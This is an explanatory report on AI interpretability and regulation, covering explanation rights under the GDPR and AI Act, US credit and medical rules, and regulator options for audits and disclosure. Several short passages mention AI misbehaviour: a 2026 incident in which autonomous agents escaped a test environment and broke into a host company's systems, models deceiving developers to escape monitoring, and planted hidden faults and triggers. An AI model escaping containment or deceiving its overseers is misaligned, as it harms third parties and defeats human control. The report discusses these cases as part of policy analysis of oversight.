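But the size of an error does not show how much it matters. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split a language model's internal representation of a concept into two parts, one of which contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped that part for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Shi and colleagues found no replication of the experiment, but the result shows how a dictionary could explain over 90% of the variance and still miss the part that drives an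 answer.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a more direct response to Rudin's objection. They want interpretability tools to come with a limit on how much the discarded detail could affect the result. An auditor could then accept an incomplete decomposition, provided that the missing part was too weak to cause the harm in question. So far this is a research agenda, which Greenspan and colleagues hope to carry out by adapting the methods physicists use to decide which small-scale details they can safely ignore to neural networks.

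### What an overseer could certify today

| Statement | Evidence | Whether an overseer could certify it |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents this concept | A probe or entry detects it in new text, and does much worse on an untrained network | Yes, for the kinds of text tested |
| This feature affects this behaviour | Changing it alters the behaviour more than a control does | Yes, for the prompts tested |
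| This graph fully explains this output | Error nodes have little influence, and the graph predicts the effects of many changes | Rarely |
| The model contains no harmful mechanism | A proven limit on what the unexplained part could do | No |

The comparison with an untrained network matters because some properties are easy to predict from any network's activations. Dictionary entries from a model trained on chess games could reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for those from an untrained network. But probes on an untrained network scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could castle, probably because this depends on how far the game has progressed. A network may also represent a concept without using it, so finding a feature does not show that it affects anything.

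An overseer who wants evidence that an entry affects a model's behavior could ask for a test like the one Shi and colleagues report on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% when the researchers added a harmful purpose to them. Suppressing one entry associated with refusals raised this to 93%. This is good evidence that the entry affects the model's answers to these questions. It is not evidence that the entry does nothing else, because the researchers did not check broadly for side effects.

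Any certificate would also need renewing when the developer changes the model. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on several tasks. The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the original model's, but the similarity for dictionary entries fell as low as 0.557. Entries switch on only above a threshold, so small changes in the raw activations can affect them greatly, and the lower figure may overstate how much the model changed. Even so, a developer could not assume that the old descriptions still applied.

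Certifying that a model has no harmful mechanism is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problem should reduce concern only slightly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful mechanism, and an audit would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. If the audit could find 95% of such mechanisms, the chance would fall to 0.6%. Nobody knows the detection rate for frontier models. Developers could estimate it by training harmful mechanisms into test models and counting how many the auditors find without being told what to look for.

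## What existing rules require

No major rule in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to show that a model has no harmful mechanism. The main rules on lending, medicine and criminal justice don't require readable models either. Many of them give someone a right to an explanation, but they differ on who gets it and how closely it must match the model.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

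The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles anyone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article restricts the kind of model a company may use.

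These rights were harder to use when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. The lender was responsible for refusing a loan but might not know how the credit agency had calculated the score. The agency knew, but could argue that it had not made the decision to refuse. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

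This also matters for readable models. In the first section's example, six of the refused applicant's ten points came from an external risk estimate that the bank's table does not explain. An applicant in the EU could argue that the bank relied heavily on that estimate, and ask the company that supplied it for an explanation.

### What counts as an adequate explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and cited trade secrecy as a reason not to reveal more. The information it did provide suggested that CK's credit standing was very good, the opposite of the assessment behind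 the refusal.

An Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list had four items:

1. the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth and address
2. the mathematical formula behind the score
3. the value that CK received for each factor
4. the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to see scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check the answer.

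That list nearly describes a scorecard. A company using boosted trees could not supply the third and fourth items in the same form, because the effect of one variable in such a model depends on the others. If the Court of Justice had adopted the list as a general minimum, it would have come close to requiring readable models for automated credit decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

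That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can give for any model, so a lender can comply even if its model is opaque. Using a readable model does not guarantee compliance. The bank's short points table would probably be intelligible enough with a sentence or two of guidance, but an additive model with thousands of terms would not be, even though each term could be plotted as a curve.

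The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal matter, because a chart of reasons that does not match the model describes a procedure the company did not apply. But the judgment sets no technical test of faithfulness and leaves open how a company should choose among several correct explanations, such as SHAP values with different baselines.

The Austrian judges worried that a company could give false information, and that CK could not detect this without seeing protected material, including other people's data. The Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming that material is protected must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever trade secrets are involved. An authority that receives the model could run it on the person's data to check the company's explanation,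 if its staff know how.

The right to an explanation of the model under Article 15 covers only fully automated decisions and scores that somebody relies on heavily. If a credit officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant may not have this right.

### The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and has stricter rules for systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness and some uses by police and courts. Annex I covers products that already have EU safety rules, including medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organization that uses it the deployer.

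Article 13 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Because of the words "where applicable", a system without that ability could still satisfy the last requirement.

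The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system in use to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. These people must also be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This wording fits a black box with a post hoc explanation at least as well as it fits a readable model, which needs fewer tools.

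The same article requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not prevent this bias. In the apartment-pricing experiments, visible coefficients made people worse at correcting a model's mistake unless the screen also showed a warning. A provider could comply with Article 14 by offering either the coefficients or the warning, and the article gives providers no reason to test which works better.

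Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Providers do not have to show that an opaque model is more accurate than a readable one, so the Act does not address Rudin's main factual claim.

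These articles do not specify how transparent a system must be. Technical standards were supposed to provide such details, but they are late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the requirements.

### The postponement

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. A lender would therefore have until December 2027 to comply with Articles 13 and 14, and the maker of an AI medical device until August 2028.

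According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission had proposed to make the requirements' start dates depend on when the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The requirements could therefore start to apply before there are standards to settle what they mean in practice. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), notes that the duties themselves have not changed.

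Many existing systems may escape the requirements for much longer. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas adds that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model, it can keep selling others of the same type if the design stays the same. A vendor could release an opaque credit model in November 2027 and still be selling it years later without meeting Article 13. Lenders usually retrain their models from time to time, which would end the exemption if authorities treat retraining as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their design.

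### A second right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the AI Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation. Someone adversely affected by a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure.

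This right is broader than the GDPR right in one way, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision. A credit officer who considers a score and then refuses the loan has based the decision partly on that score. But the explanation can be shallower. The bank must say what part the score played and what else counted, but it could arguably do so without explaining how the model calculated the score.

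Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR already provides it for fully automated refusals. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right.

It is doubtful that anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The Omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The exemption for existing systems could also limit the right, because it covers all "operators", including deployers, and refers to the whole Act, not just the postponed sections. Every credit model now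 in use was on the market before December 2027, so a literal reading of the exemption would leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to until then.

A court might read the texts differently, since it would be odd for the EU to bring a right into force and leave it without effect for 16 months. But for now, the GDPR gives a refused applicant a much safer basis for a request.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

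US law entitles applicants who are refused credit to reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

The more detailed official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender used a credit scoring system, it must give only factors that the system actually scored and can't leave out a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The bank in the first section could give "level of external risk estimate" as a reason without mentioning the six points or the thresholds of 70 and 79.

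The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the passing mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

These are two different baselines, and changing the baseline can change the main reason for a refusal, as it did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. Two banks with identical models could therefore give the same applicant different main reasons, and both could comply. The commentary assumes that each factor has its own score, as in a scorecard. With boosted trees, the lender first has to divide the prediction among the factors, for example with SHAP, and Regulation B does not specify how.

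In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, stated that lenders cannot use complex algorithms if doing so means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, it warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, from September 2023, the bureau told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form if that was not the real reason.

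The 2022 circular comes closer than any other text here to restricting black boxes in lending, although only those whose explanations a lender cannot check. But circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the law, and in May 2025 it withdrew dozens of documents at once. If the circulars were withdrawn, lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. They would lose a clear official statement that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to do so.

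### Guidance on bank models

Bank supervisors, by contrast, are concerned with whether a faulty model could cost the bank money. From 2011 their main guidance was a letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models.

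The guidance mentions interpretability once, in discussing how validators should assess whether a model is conceptually sound. For some models, they may evaluate the theory behind the model. For others, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank that uses boosted trees could therefore compare them with another model instead of trying to explain them. Validators should also compare predictions with later outcomes, the kind of evidence that supporters of tested performance prefer.

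Readable models still have some advantage. The agencies state that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, and they expect more rigorous testing of models that are more complex or more important to the business. A bank that chooses a short scorecard over a model with 10,000 decision trees could reasonably do less validation. It probably could not skip validation, because the guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules from its definition of a model only if no statistical theory underlies them, and an algorithm that learns a scorecard's points from past borrowers relies on statistics.

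The agencies accept that vendors may keep their code, data and methods secret from banks. Banks should still understand the vendor's design and monitor the model's performance. When the model is secret, monitoring may be the only one of these that a bank can do well.

None of this guidance is binding. The agencies state that they will not criticize a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices resulting from poor model management. To act against a model that nobody at the bank understands, a supervisor would have to show that it was unsafe, not just opaque.

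The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers other AI models. Banks therefore have the least guidance on the models that are hardest to understand. A bank that used a language model to decide on loans would still have to give applicants specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the reasons the model writes may not match what it computed.

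The version of *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) sent to national banks also cancels the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. It mentions that the agencies plan to request information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Clinical software

US medical law gives developers a reason to make software that doctors can check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, so its developer doesn't need the authorization that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for many devices. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, enable health professionals to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat a patient.

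The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was developed on and how well it did in clinical testing. A doctor also needs to see the patient information that the software used. The test is whether the doctor can check the recommendation, whatever form the model takes. An opaque model might pass if the doctor could reach the same conclusion from the evidence on the screen, but a points table makes this easier.

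Another condition excludes software that analyzes medical images or signals. Mirai and AsymMirai both read mammograms, so both would count as devices, even though AsymMirai is easier to follow. A calculator for the 2HELPS2B seizure score might qualify because it only adds up a specialist's findings, but a network that detected the same findings in the raw signal would not.

The developer of software that fails the test has to treat it as a device. The FDA has authorized many devices that use opaque neural networks, largely on evidence of how they perform. The law therefore regulates software more lightly if doctors can check it, but still allows software they can't check.

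### Risk scores in court

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that a judge could consider a risk score from COMPAS, a tool whose method was secret, at sentencing. Eric Loomis had argued that using the score violated his right to due process because nobody outside the company that made COMPAS could check how it weighed the inputs. The court rejected this argument because Loomis could see the score and check the answers to the questions behind it, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

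But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and from making it the determining factor in the sentence. It also required reports that contain a COMPAS score to carry written warnings for judges, including that the company keeps the method secret and that some studies have questioned whether the scores are fair to minority defendants.

A warning does not help a judge work out how far to adjust a score. Checking the answers can reveal typing errors but not mistakes in the formula. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the decision stands in Wisconsin but does not bind other states.

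In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court held that a defendant was entitled to see the full results of the LSI-R, a risk assessment checklist. A 2019 Idaho law on pretrial risk assessments opens the records that developers used to build and validate a tool to public inspection, and bars developers from citing trade secrets to withhold them from a defendant.

Idaho's law would prevent a company from keeping a tool like COMPAS secret in that setting. It would not stop a court from using a large ensemble of decision trees, as long as the developer published it. Idaho required only disclosure, although it could have required a formula that people can follow and lost little accuracy. The best readable models are nearly as accurate as black boxes at predicting most kinds of reoffending.

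### Frontier models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Omnibus did not postpone. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce serious risks. They can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

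The code's chapter on safety deals mainly with what a model can do, how developers keep risks acceptable and how they protect the weights from theft. It doesn't require developers to decompose a model or explain its internal workings. It lists transparency into a model's chain of thought as an example of an emerging safety measure, but a developer could provide that without using sparse autoencoders or similar methods.

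California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Examining the model's internals might help a developer detect such deception, but the law does not require developers to do this.

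New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. It too regulates plans, disclosure and incidents, but not how well anyone understands the model.

Developers can choose to include interpretability research in the frameworks they publish. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they follow those frameworks, so only a company that promised to examine a model's internals before release would have a legal reason to do it. Researchers still cannot explain much of a large network, so a law that demanded full understanding would currently amount to a ban on frontier models.

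### The rules compared

| Rule | What it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An explanation for the person affected | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Output that deployers and overseers can interpret | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the decision | Formally in force, but may cover almost no systems yet |
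| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Specific reasons for a refusal | In force |
| SR 26-2 | Neither a readable model nor an explanation | Guidance that is not enforceable |
| 21st Century Cures Act | A basis that doctors can review, or regulation as a device | In force |
| *State v. Loomis* | Neither, but limits on use and written warnings | Applies in Wisconsin |
| Idaho's law on pretrial tools | Public records of how developers built the tool | In force |
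| EU code of practice | Neither | Voluntary |
| SB 53 | Neither | In force |
| RAISE Act | Neither | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

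## How a regulator could choose

Most current rules entitle people to reasons or information and leave the choice of model to the company. A regulator that wanted to influence that choice could ban unnecessary black boxes, make companies justify them, restrict their uses, or wait and punish bad results. These options put the burden of proof on different people, and several hardly work for frontier models.

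### Rudin's two mandates

Rudin's stronger proposal would bar companies from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The company would have to show that no such interpretable model exists, and selling a black box when there is one could count as false advertising. She thinks this could at least stop companies from selling black-box models that predict reoffending, and possibly some that produce credit scores.

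Nobody can prove that no readable model would do as well as a company's own. The company can show only that it searched for one and failed, and it has little reason to search hard. The regulator would have to decide how much searching is enough, or wait for a competitor or a researcher to build such a model. Researchers did this with FICO's data in 2018, but only because FICO had released the data. A lender that keeps its records private would face few challengers.

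Under Rudin's weaker proposal, a company could deploy a black box but would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers and critics could then judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the opacity. Complying would take little work, since the company already has the data and mainly needs an analyst's time. The company would also have to try interpretable methods, and Rudin expects fear of criticism to make it try carefully.

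A company could evade this duty by deliberately building a bad readable model. A lender that wanted to keep its boosted trees could set a very high λ, the penalty for extra rules, get a crude rule list and report a wide gap. It could also use logistic regression on raw numbers, the weak baseline in many credit studies. To make this harder, a regulator could name the methods that companies must try, such as an additive model and an optimized points table, and rerun a sample of the comparisons itself.

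### Options from financial supervisors

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest in a 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute that supervisors make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. The developer would show how much the complex model improves on simpler ones across scenarios with substantially different inputs. This resembles Rudin's reporting duty, except that a supervisor reads the comparison and can reject the model. The scenarios are useful because a small improvement on a random sample of past loans may disappear in a recession.

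Supervisors could also set stricter requirements for riskier uses. A chatbot that helps bank staff search documents would need little explanation, while a model that refuses mortgages would need much more. Banks already rate their models by risk, so this would be easy to introduce. But complexity usually raises a model's rating, so the strictest requirements would apply to the models that are hardest to explain. According to CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss commentary on banking law, applying current guidelines strictly would in effect ban the most advanced models.

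The Institute paper proposes waivers to get around this. A bank could use a complex model that fell slightly short of the standard on explanation if it was "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would have to test the model's outputs often for consistency, monitor it closely and install a circuit breaker, which halts the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. For important uses, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a serious flaw. A lender that switched off its credit model would still have applications to assess, so it would probably need to keep a readable model in reserve. The weak point is the size of the permitted shortfall, which the paper does not define and CDBF treats with caution.

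Models that calculate a bank's required capital raise a different problem, because the bank benefits if its model rates its loans as safe. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter output floor, which limits how far a model can reduce the requirement. Suppose the standard formula requires $100 million and the floor is 80%. The bank must then hold at least $80 million, even if its model calculates $60 million. The supervisor can enforce the floor without understanding the model. But a floor on the total does not stop the model from rating risky borrowers as safe, and it reduces the reward for building a better model.

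The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence*, published by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) in July 2025, suggests similar options. Insurers could deploy only simple models, or use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. For example, a car insurer might train boosted trees, find the drivers whose claims they predict better than its pricing formula does, and add the missing variable to the formula. Customers' prices would still come from a formula that people could follow.

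Another of its options is to allow complex models if insurers also use tools such as SHAP or LIME. In the paper's sample explanation to a customer, driving history had a 40% impact on the premium. The customer cannot check or properly interpret that figure without knowing the baseline. IAIS acknowledges these tools' limitations and suggests guardrails, human oversight or a simpler model where the tools fall short. Most of this is advice about what insurers "could" do, so the choice remains largely theirs. Even so, GFIA's *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be 'balanced and proportionate'* (2025), the industry's response to the draft, warned that overly prescriptive guidance could soon become obsolete and hold insurers back.

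All these options are harder to apply when a vendor built the model. In a UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a bank must treat a vendor's model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it, so the vendor has to explain the model to make the sale.

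### Before training, before deployment or after

Gillis and colleagues distinguish the stage a rule applies to from the time when the regulator checks compliance. A ban on all complex models applies before training. It is easy to enforce because the regulator only has to check the model's form, but it applies regardless of what could be learned from the data.

Rudin's stronger mandate applies between training and deployment, because two models must exist before anyone can compare their accuracy. Regulators can't check a loan officer this way, because nobody can fully describe in advance how the officer will decide. Checking a model before deployment prevents harm, but the regulator may need the training data and staff who can use it.

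After deployment, the regulator can look at results, but these depend partly on luck. In Gillis and colleagues' example of three lending policies, the lender's expected profit without regulation is 4 and the regulator's expected benefit is 2. If the regulator punishes every bad outcome by cutting the lender's profit to −6, the lender avoids the risky policy even when good times are likely. Its expected profit falls to 2.5, while the regulator's expected benefit stays at 2. With a milder penalty that only wiped out the profit, the lender would choose the risky policy only when good times were likely, and the regulator's expected benefit would rise to 2.75. But to find the right penalty, the regulator needs a fair idea of the lender's profits and odds.

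A regulator can also set a rule for one stage and check compliance at a later one. It might require every lender to compare its model with an interpretable one before deployment, but read the comparison only if refusal rates later differed sharply between groups. This requires fewer inspections but lets some harm happen before the regulator checks.

### One lender and three models

Suppose a lender with 100,000 applicants a year has trained three models. Boosted trees have an AUC of 0.80, an additive model 0.79 and a ten-line points table 0.76. With the default rate and costs assumed in the section on credit scoring, choosing the additive model over the trees would cost about $1 million a year, or $12 per loan.

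Whether the additive model is "equally accurate" depends on who defines the term. A statistician might ask if the gap is larger than chance could explain. If the lender tests both models on 10,000 past loans, 10% of which defaulted, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the trees count as better. With only 2,000 loans, the interval is −0.7 to 2.7 points, and the same two models count as equal. Both intervals assume a correlation of 0.9 between the two AUCs from sample to sample. A large lender could therefore use this test to justify a black box even if its real advantage were very small.

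A fixed margin would avoid this. The additive model counts as equal if the margin is two points but not if it is half a point. No technical argument can determine the right margin, but the regulator can at least ask whether a model that examiners can read is worth $12 per loan. The regulator should set the margin before lenders report their results, because a lender whose trees are one point ahead will argue for half a point.

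The definition of "interpretable" makes an even larger difference. The trees lead by one point if additive models qualify, and by four if only short points tables do. A lender that wants to keep its trees therefore has a reason to argue for a strict definition. Rudin thinks there can be no all-purpose definition and wants a broad one adapted to each field. For consumer credit, a regulator could list acceptable forms, such as additive models with no more than 20 curves. It could also test whether credit officers can work out a score and spot a planted mistake, which would provide better evidence but cost more.

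| Tool | Who has to prove what | Likely result for this lender |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on complex models | The lender, that its model has a permitted form | Additive model, or the points table under a strict definition |
| Rudin's stronger mandate | The lender, that no readable model is as accurate | Additive model with a two-point margin, trees with a half-point margin |
| Rudin's reporting duty | Nobody, but the lender must publish both AUCs | Trees, unless criticism changes the lender's mind |
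| Justification against a challenger | The lender, that the gain is worth the complexity | Trees only if they keep their lead in other scenarios |
| Waiver | The lender, that the trees are clearly better and nearly explainable | Additive model |
| Complex models only as challengers | Nobody | Additive model, perhaps improved with what the trees reveal |
| Penalties after deployment | The regulator, that the model caused harm | Trees |

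Consumer lending would probably be in a strict risk tier, but the tier alone would not decide the case. An output floor would limit how much capital the lender could save by using the trees, but it would not affect who gets a loan. A regulator worried mainly about a racial gap in approvals could also permit the trees under a targeted audit. That would make sense only if the trees still had an advantage after the lender had adjusted them to pass the audit.

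### Limits on high-stakes uses

No interpretable model has the general abilities of a frontier model, so Rudin's stronger mandate would permit every frontier model. Her reporting duty would reveal a gap in ability that everyone already knows about. Waivers would not suit frontier models either, because they fall far short of any normal standard of explanation.

These tools become useful again if the regulator applies them to a task instead of a model. Good readable models exist for approving loans, so a bank that uses a language model for this should have to show that it predicts default better than an additive model does on the same past loans. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a lack of explainability may restrict language models to low-risk activities. A bank or insurer that does use one for something important could follow the IAIS's advice to design systems that fail safely or pass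 the case to a person when conditions are unfamiliar.

Such limits can sacrifice a good deal of performance if the frontier model really is better, for example at reading medical notes. They are also hard to enforce, since a credit officer could ask a chatbot about an application and record the answer as their own judgement. They do little about dangers that come from a model's abilities, such as its being used to help build a biological weapon.

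### Funding and small public models

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues for speeding up interpretability research, partly because it would help the United States use advanced systems safely in high-stakes settings. Some of the funding for this research could go to readable designs. Rudin suggests lump-sum payments, which would cost little for a points table. A weight-sparse language model would cost far more, though a government might still pay for one, about as capable as GPT-3, to use as a research tool. Companies raise few objections to funding because it doesn't require them to prove anything, but they can also ignore the results.

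In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring developers to release a small "analog" of a frontier model within one to three months of deploying it. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, and would be trained on the same data and taught to imitate the larger model. Outside researchers could then look for problems in the analog and pass on what they learned. They estimate that computing and hosting for an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, excluding staff and the required security evaluation.

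The plan depends on findings carrying over from small models to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed a small model's behaviour by editing its activations, then made the same change in a larger model. In one, a hidden trigger that had worked almost every time worked less than 5% of the time after the edit. But the larger models in these experiments were at most about eight times the size of the smaller ones, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. A small model may also lack the rare features that an auditor most wants to find.

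Developers would worry that the plan helps competitors. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that a small model cannot replace the large one, and that the wide range of permitted sizes would hide the frontier model's exact scale. They compare the plan to the disclosures that allow other companies to make generic drugs. However, a drug company gets years of patent protection before generics appear, while an AI developer would get three months at most.

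### Evidence about internals, in stages

A regulator could instead ask for evidence about the frontier model itself. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that it was too early to require this, writing that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He proposed that developers disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, and supported export controls on chips partly to give researchers more time. Disclosure takes little effort, but it would also suit Anthropic, which hoped to gain a commercial advantage from its interpretability research.

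Setting standards too early is risky. If a law required developers to provide sparse autoencoders that explained 75% of the variance in a model's activations, a developer could comply without having found the model's own features. The partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained 79%.

Regulators could start with pilot audits of medium-sized open models, as *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) proposes. The audits would check, for example, whether others can reproduce a finding and whether changing a part of the model has the intended effect. The results could later inform certification, insurance and procurement. Auditors could then practise on models with planted faults. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team hid a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. If auditors regularly found 19 out of 20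 planted faults in models similar to those on the market, a regulator would have good reason to make such audits compulsory.

Nobody can say when a regulator could require proof that a model has no dangerous mechanism. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes verifying this as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

Anthropic has moved from advocating disclosure to advocating compulsory testing. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for qualified third parties to test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under this proposal, the government could block a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. Anthropic's accompanying framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient.

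None of the elements that Amodei lists requires anyone to examine a model's internals. His proposal is closer to the case for tested performance than to either side of the interpretability debate, and it has the same weakness, since tests can miss rare or deliberately hidden behaviour. Amodei accepts that laws written too early can create pointless work and miss the main risks, so he would limit the government's power to those four areas and add protections against political favouritism. The rules would apply only above a threshold of computing power, so small companies would mostly avoid the cost.

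### How much access evaluators need

Third-party tests are only as good as the access evaluators get. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

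Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors would gain from greater access to a model. They trained small networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many of that model's responses it received.

In the first test, the auditor estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Seeing the classifier's hidden layers reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while seeing more of its responses reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor was reasonably large. The classifiers had five inputs, but the result makes sense for larger models too, because the gap is a difference between outputs. A regulator that wants to check a lender for unequal treatment should therefore ask for more data before disputing trade secret claims over the model's internals.

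Access mattered much more when the developer might cheat. In the second test, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing. On average, the AUC rose by 0.08 when the auditor also saw the model's raw score, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by 0.05 with the first.

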